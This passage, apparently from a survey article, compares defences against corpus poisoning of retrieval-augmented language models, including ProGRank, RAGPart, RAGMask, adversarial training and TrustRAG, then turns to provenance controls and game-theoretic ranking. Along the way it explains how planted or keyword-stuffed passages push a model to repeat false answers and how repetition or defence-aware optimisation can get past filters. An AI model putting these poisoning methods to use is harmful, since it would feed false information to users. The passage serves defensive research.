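Neither defence can stop a false document that matches the question without any added text. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a document claiming that the capital of France is Berlin. The document is about the right subject, and embedding models measure similarity without checking whether a claim is true.

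### Penalising unstable matches

*ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) disturbs passages at random without deleting anything from them. It assumes that an optimised passage often owes its high score to a few fragile features, so small disturbances should affect its match with the query more than they affect an honest passage's.

For each candidate, the system scores the query and passage about 20 times, randomly hiding some of the passage's tokens and switching off parts of the embedding model. Each time, it computes a gradient that shows how the similarity would change if a small, fixed set of the model's own parameters moved slightly. It then measures how consistent these gradients are:

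consistency = length of the average gradient / root mean square of the gradients' lengths.

If every run gives the same gradient, the consistency is 1. If half the runs give (1, 0) and the other half give (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5) and the consistency is its length, 0.71. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the consistency, which is 0 in the first case and 0.35 in the second. Another penalty depends on how far the least stable runs are from the average.

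The system subtracts both penalties from the similarity score. To avoid reordering passages that have no chance of reaching the top k, it multiplies the penalties by a factor meant to be near 1 for high-scoring passages and near 0 for low-scoring ones. With cosine similarities, however, the published formula gives both groups similar factors. A passage 0.2 above the midpoint gets 0.55, and one 0.2 below gets 0.45.

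The second penalty can also approach 6, while cosine similarity never exceeds 1, so stability can outweigh relevance in the final ranking. The retrieval results are consistent with this. For about 70% of questions in Natural Questions and MS MARCO, all the planted passages missed the top 50. Each question had 50 honest passages, so a planted passage could miss the top 50 only by falling almost to the bottom.

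Yin and colleagues compared ProGRank with three other defences. GRADA reranks passages using a graph of how they relate to one another, GMTP looks for improbable tokens, and RAGuard repeatedly leaves out one passage to see what changes. The table shows average results for three attacks. A language model judged whether each answer repeated the false claim.

| Defence | Answer attack rate, HotpotQA (%) | Natural Questions (%) | MS MARCO (%) | Correct answers under attack, average (%) | Seconds per query |
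|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2 | 75.6 | 89.1 | 8.5 | |
| GRADA | 8.1 | 5.5 | 2.7 | 42.6 | 0.9 |
| GMTP | 2.1 | 9.3 | 6.9 | 22.2 | 14.6 |
| RAGuard | 37.7 | 30.7 | 38.5 | 40.2 | 118.2 |
| ProGRank | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.6 | 4.7 |

ProGRank had the lowest attack rates, but GRADA led to slightly more correct answers and was five times faster. A defence can stop the false answer without restoring the right one, for example if the model outputs "I don't know".

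The zero success rates may also rest on very few questions. Several of ProGRank's accuracy figures have standard deviations that match ten yes-or-no results, such as 0.516 for an accuracy of 40%, while many of the deviations for the undefended system match about 100 results. An attack that fails on all ten questions could still have a true success rate as high as 26% (at 95% confidence).

Without an attack, ProGRank lowered answer quality, measured by word overlap with the correct answers, from 0.440 to 0.304 on HotpotQA. The score fell slightly on MS MARCO and rose on Natural Questions, though that rise was well within the reported variation.

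These tests also leave out the easiest attack, the version of PoisonedRAG that copies the question. Yin and colleagues ran only the optimised version. They say that not every planted passage is unstable, and fluent text that matches a question throughout has few fragile features to disturb.

### Training the retriever on planted passages

In ordinary training, a dense retriever learns to place a question near relevant passages and away from irrelevant ones. Adversarial training adds planted passages to the irrelevant group, so the model learns to give them low scores.

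Training a retriever to resist planted passages takes thousands of examples, and Pathmanathan and colleagues found that generating a single optimised text could take up to an hour. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) presents a faster method, in which trained models produce text that differs in wording from a target document but has a similar vector. Training on these texts reduced the attack's success without harming normal retrieval, but the paper describes these results as preliminary.

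The retrained model may still be vulnerable to unfamiliar kinds of attack, as the detectors of Chen, He and colleagues were. An attacker with access to the new weights can also run the search again. A convincing test would therefore use new passages generated against the retrained model, not those made for the old one.

Retraining the model, like switching to another, requires the operator to recompute every vector in the index. Li and colleagues found that existing retrievers differ widely in vulnerability, so an operator could compare several before training one.

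### Thirteen attacks and seven defences

Defences are hard to compare across papers because each paper uses its own questions and attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested 13 attacks and seven defences on the same system, using the same sets of 100 questions. The system retrieved five passages with Contriever and answered with GPT-4o-mini.

Seven of the attacks aimed at a chosen wrong answer. The table averages their results on Natural Questions.

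| Defence | Chosen wrong answer (%) | Correct answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 14 |
| Paraphrasing the question | 79 | 12 |
| Perplexity filter | 78 | 14 |
| Vector-length filter | 78 | 14 |
| AstuteRAG | 52 | 40 |
| InstructRAG | 50 | 45 |
| RobustRAG | 27 | 43 |
| TrustRAG | 4 | 71 |

Paraphrasing, like the two filters discussed earlier, made almost no difference. AstuteRAG and InstructRAG change how the language model uses the passages, and both worked much better against attacks that try to make the model refuse to answer. TrustRAG, which combines filtering with changes to how the model answers, did best by far. Zhang and colleagues still conclude that such combinations only partly solve the problem. Their conclusion covers 15 collections, so the 4% on Natural Questions may not be typical.

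RobustRAG, like the voting defence that Qian tested, has the model answer from each passage separately. This cut the average attack rate from 78% to 27%, but the model answered correctly only 43% of the time. Pathmanathan and colleagues point out that the method assumes each relevant passage can answer the question alone and that the retriever returns enough of them. It therefore suits a question about a kettle's noise level better than one that requires facts from two documents. Planted passages can also win the vote if they fill most of the places, which caps and MMR could help prevent.

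Zhang and colleagues expanded each collection with more passages that contained the correct answers, which worked better than most of the defences. For PoisonedRAG with a copied question, the answer attack rate on Natural Questions fell from 62% to 11% with a medium expansion and 3% with a large one. Correct answers rose from 27% to 65% and 89% respectively.

This fits the condition for entering the top k. In the original collection, the retriever found only one correct passage for most questions, which left room for planted ones. Any planted passages that still got in were also contradicted by a larger number of correct passages.

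CorruptRAG-AK, an attack designed to make each planted text as persuasive as possible, still succeeded 50% of the time after the medium expansion and 20% after the large one. The researchers knew which questions the attacker would target, but an operator would have to guess. The operator could start with common questions that have few good passages.

Retrieving up to 30 passages from the original collection did not stop most attacks on Natural Questions, because the additional passages were mostly irrelevant. A larger k therefore helps mainly when the collection has more correct passages to return.

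### When the attacker knows the defence

Most of these results come from attacks designed against undefended systems. An attacker who knows about a defence can optimise text against it, as Qian did with a reranker.

Yin and colleagues tested attacks adapted to ProGRank. The average answer attack rate rose from zero to 1.6% on HotpotQA, 3.4% on Natural Questions and 1.9% on MS MARCO. These low rates are encouraging, but the same team designed both the defence and the attacks, and other attackers might find better ones.

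Pathmanathan and colleagues did not report a similar test for RAGPart. They argue that an attacker would need unusually long vectors to dominate the average, and that an operator could detect them. But this assumes that only some fragments contain the planted text. If all five fragments closely match the question, their average will too, even if none of the vectors is unusually long.

Repetition may also help a stuffed document get past RAGMask. In the simplified calculation used earlier for mean pooling, one copy of a six-word query among 60 unrelated words gives a similarity of 0.10, and hiding that copy lowers it to zero. With ten copies, the similarity is 0.71, and hiding one lowers it only to 0.67. A deletion threshold of 0.05 would therefore remove the single copy but leave all ten. A threshold of 0.01 would catch the ten copies but do more harm to honest documents. A real embedding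 model could behave differently, so this needs an experiment.

The two measures would work better if combined with a check for repeated word sequences before indexing. To get past all three, an attacker would have to write several reworded versions of the message that each match the question. That is harder than pasting in copies, but a language model could do it easily.

### Recording sources and limiting who can write

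An operator can also rank passages by where they came from. This requires a record of each chunk's provenance, meaning its author, source, date and approver. The system has to keep that record with the chunk at every stage, because a retriever that stores only text and vectors can't distinguish a manufacturer's manual from a comment pasted below it.

If a chunk contains the end of a trusted article and the start of a reader's comment, no single label is accurate for the whole chunk. Splitting the text wherever the author changes solves this and stops a comment from benefiting from the article's relevance.

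The system can adjust scores by provenance, for example by subtracting 0.05 from passages by unknown authors. In the kettle example with k at 3, the planted chunk falls from 0.75 to 0.70 and misses the top three, where the last honest chunk scores 0.74. A truthful owner with a new account would get the same penalty, so the rule favors established sources over newcomers. It also doesn't stop someone from paying for an article on a trusted site.

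Limiting who can add text is a stronger defence than adjusting scores, because an attacker who can't add a passage has nothing to optimise. In a company archive, an operator might let only certain employees publish manuals and keep customers' messages in a separate index. The retriever would then search only the manuals for questions about safety procedures. The operator could also review new documents before making them searchable.

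These controls are much weaker on the open web, where a search engine can't decide who publishes. They also don't stop an authorised employee from uploading a false document, or an outsider from using a stolen account. Provenance records are still useful after an attack, because an operator who finds one planted passage can look up and remove everything else from the same account.

### Ranking when authors respond

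The experiments above measure how well a ranking works on a fixed collection. The probability ranking principle, which underlies most retrieval methods, also assumes a fixed collection. According to this principle, a system serves users best by ordering documents by their estimated probability of relevance.

Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, proved that this can give users worse results once authors change their documents in response to the ranking. They describe a page with some sections on a popular subject that many other pages cover and others with unique information. If the page ranks poorly for popular queries, its author may cut the unique sections. The page may then rank higher, but people looking for that information lose it.

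In a small example of how the problem arises, 60 out of 100 searches are about kettle noise and 40 are about descaling. Two authors can each write one page, and each wants it to win as many searches as possible. The table shows the percentage of searchers each author's page would satisfy.

| Author | Page on noise | Page on descaling |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 | 90 |
| Ben | 45 | 30 |

Ana would rank first on either subject, so she writes about noise and gets 60 searches. Ben would get none if he competed with her on noise, so he writes about descaling. Together they satisfy 42 searchers (30 + 12). If they swapped subjects, they would satisfy 63 (27 + 36), but Ana could then gain 20 searches by switching back to noise.

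Now suppose the search engine chooses at random which page to put first when both cover the same subject. If Ana is writing about descaling, switching to noise would get her about 30 searches instead of the 40 she has, so she stays. The better arrangement is now stable, but so is the worse one, so randomness makes the better result possible without guaranteeing it.

Ben Basat and colleagues found that the probability ranking principle is optimal when each document covers one topic and every author writes equally well about all topics. It can be suboptimal when authors have different strengths or documents cover several topics, and in some of these cases a partly random ranking serves users better. Much of their analysis involves only two competing publishers.

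Adding randomness to the ranking also reduces the reward for small gains from stuffing. Under a strict ranking, a page that raises its score from 0.73 to 0.75 moves from second place to first if its rival has 0.74. If the system instead chose the first result with probabilities proportional to the scores, the page's chance of coming first would rise only from 49.7% to 50.3%. The drawback is that a page scoring 0.25 would beat one scoring 0.75 a quarter of the time. In *The Ranking Game*, Ben Basat and Kravi (2016) simulated publishers who stuff their pages with query words, and Ben Basat and colleagues cite the simulation as showing the merits of partly random ranking.

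Another concern is whether authors ever stop rewriting. In game-theoretic models, they stop at a Nash equilibrium, where no author can gain by changing only their own document. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (2018) proves that ranking by relevance leads to an equilibrium in its model if authors keep making changes that improve their results. Madmon, Pipano and colleagues (2023), in *The Search for Stability*, found that ranking by relevance often doesn't lead to one when authors also want to stay close to their original documents. They propose other ranking functions for that case.

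Competing for several queries makes stability even harder to achieve. In the model in *Competitive Retrieval* (Nachimovsky and Raiber, 2024), each author divides a page among several queries, and the page scores best for a query when it devotes a certain share of its text to that query. With two authors and three queries, an equilibrium exists only if that ideal share is at most half. Even then, authors who each respond to the other's latest version can cycle without reaching it.

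In ranking competitions between students, Nachimovsky and Raiber also found that one document was much less likely to rank highly for several phrasings of the same question with a neural ranker than with an older ranker based on hand-chosen features. The neural ranker's results varied more between phrasings, which makes semantic stuffing harder but search less consistent for users who word a question differently.

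Rewarding variety can prevent authors from settling too. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) analyses two ranking methods that do this, one of them based on MMR. Neither guarantees an equilibrium, because the best position for one document depends on how much it differs from the others, and their authors can change those too. The paper shows how to design ranking functions that reward variety and guarantee an equilibrium, but it finds a trade-off between variety and stability. Its model covers legitimate rewriting by authors who know the ranking function, not spam.

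Ben Basat and colleagues argue that training ranking functions on a fixed set of documents, as developers usually do, favors functions that rank today's pages well even if those functions encourage authors to write worse ones.
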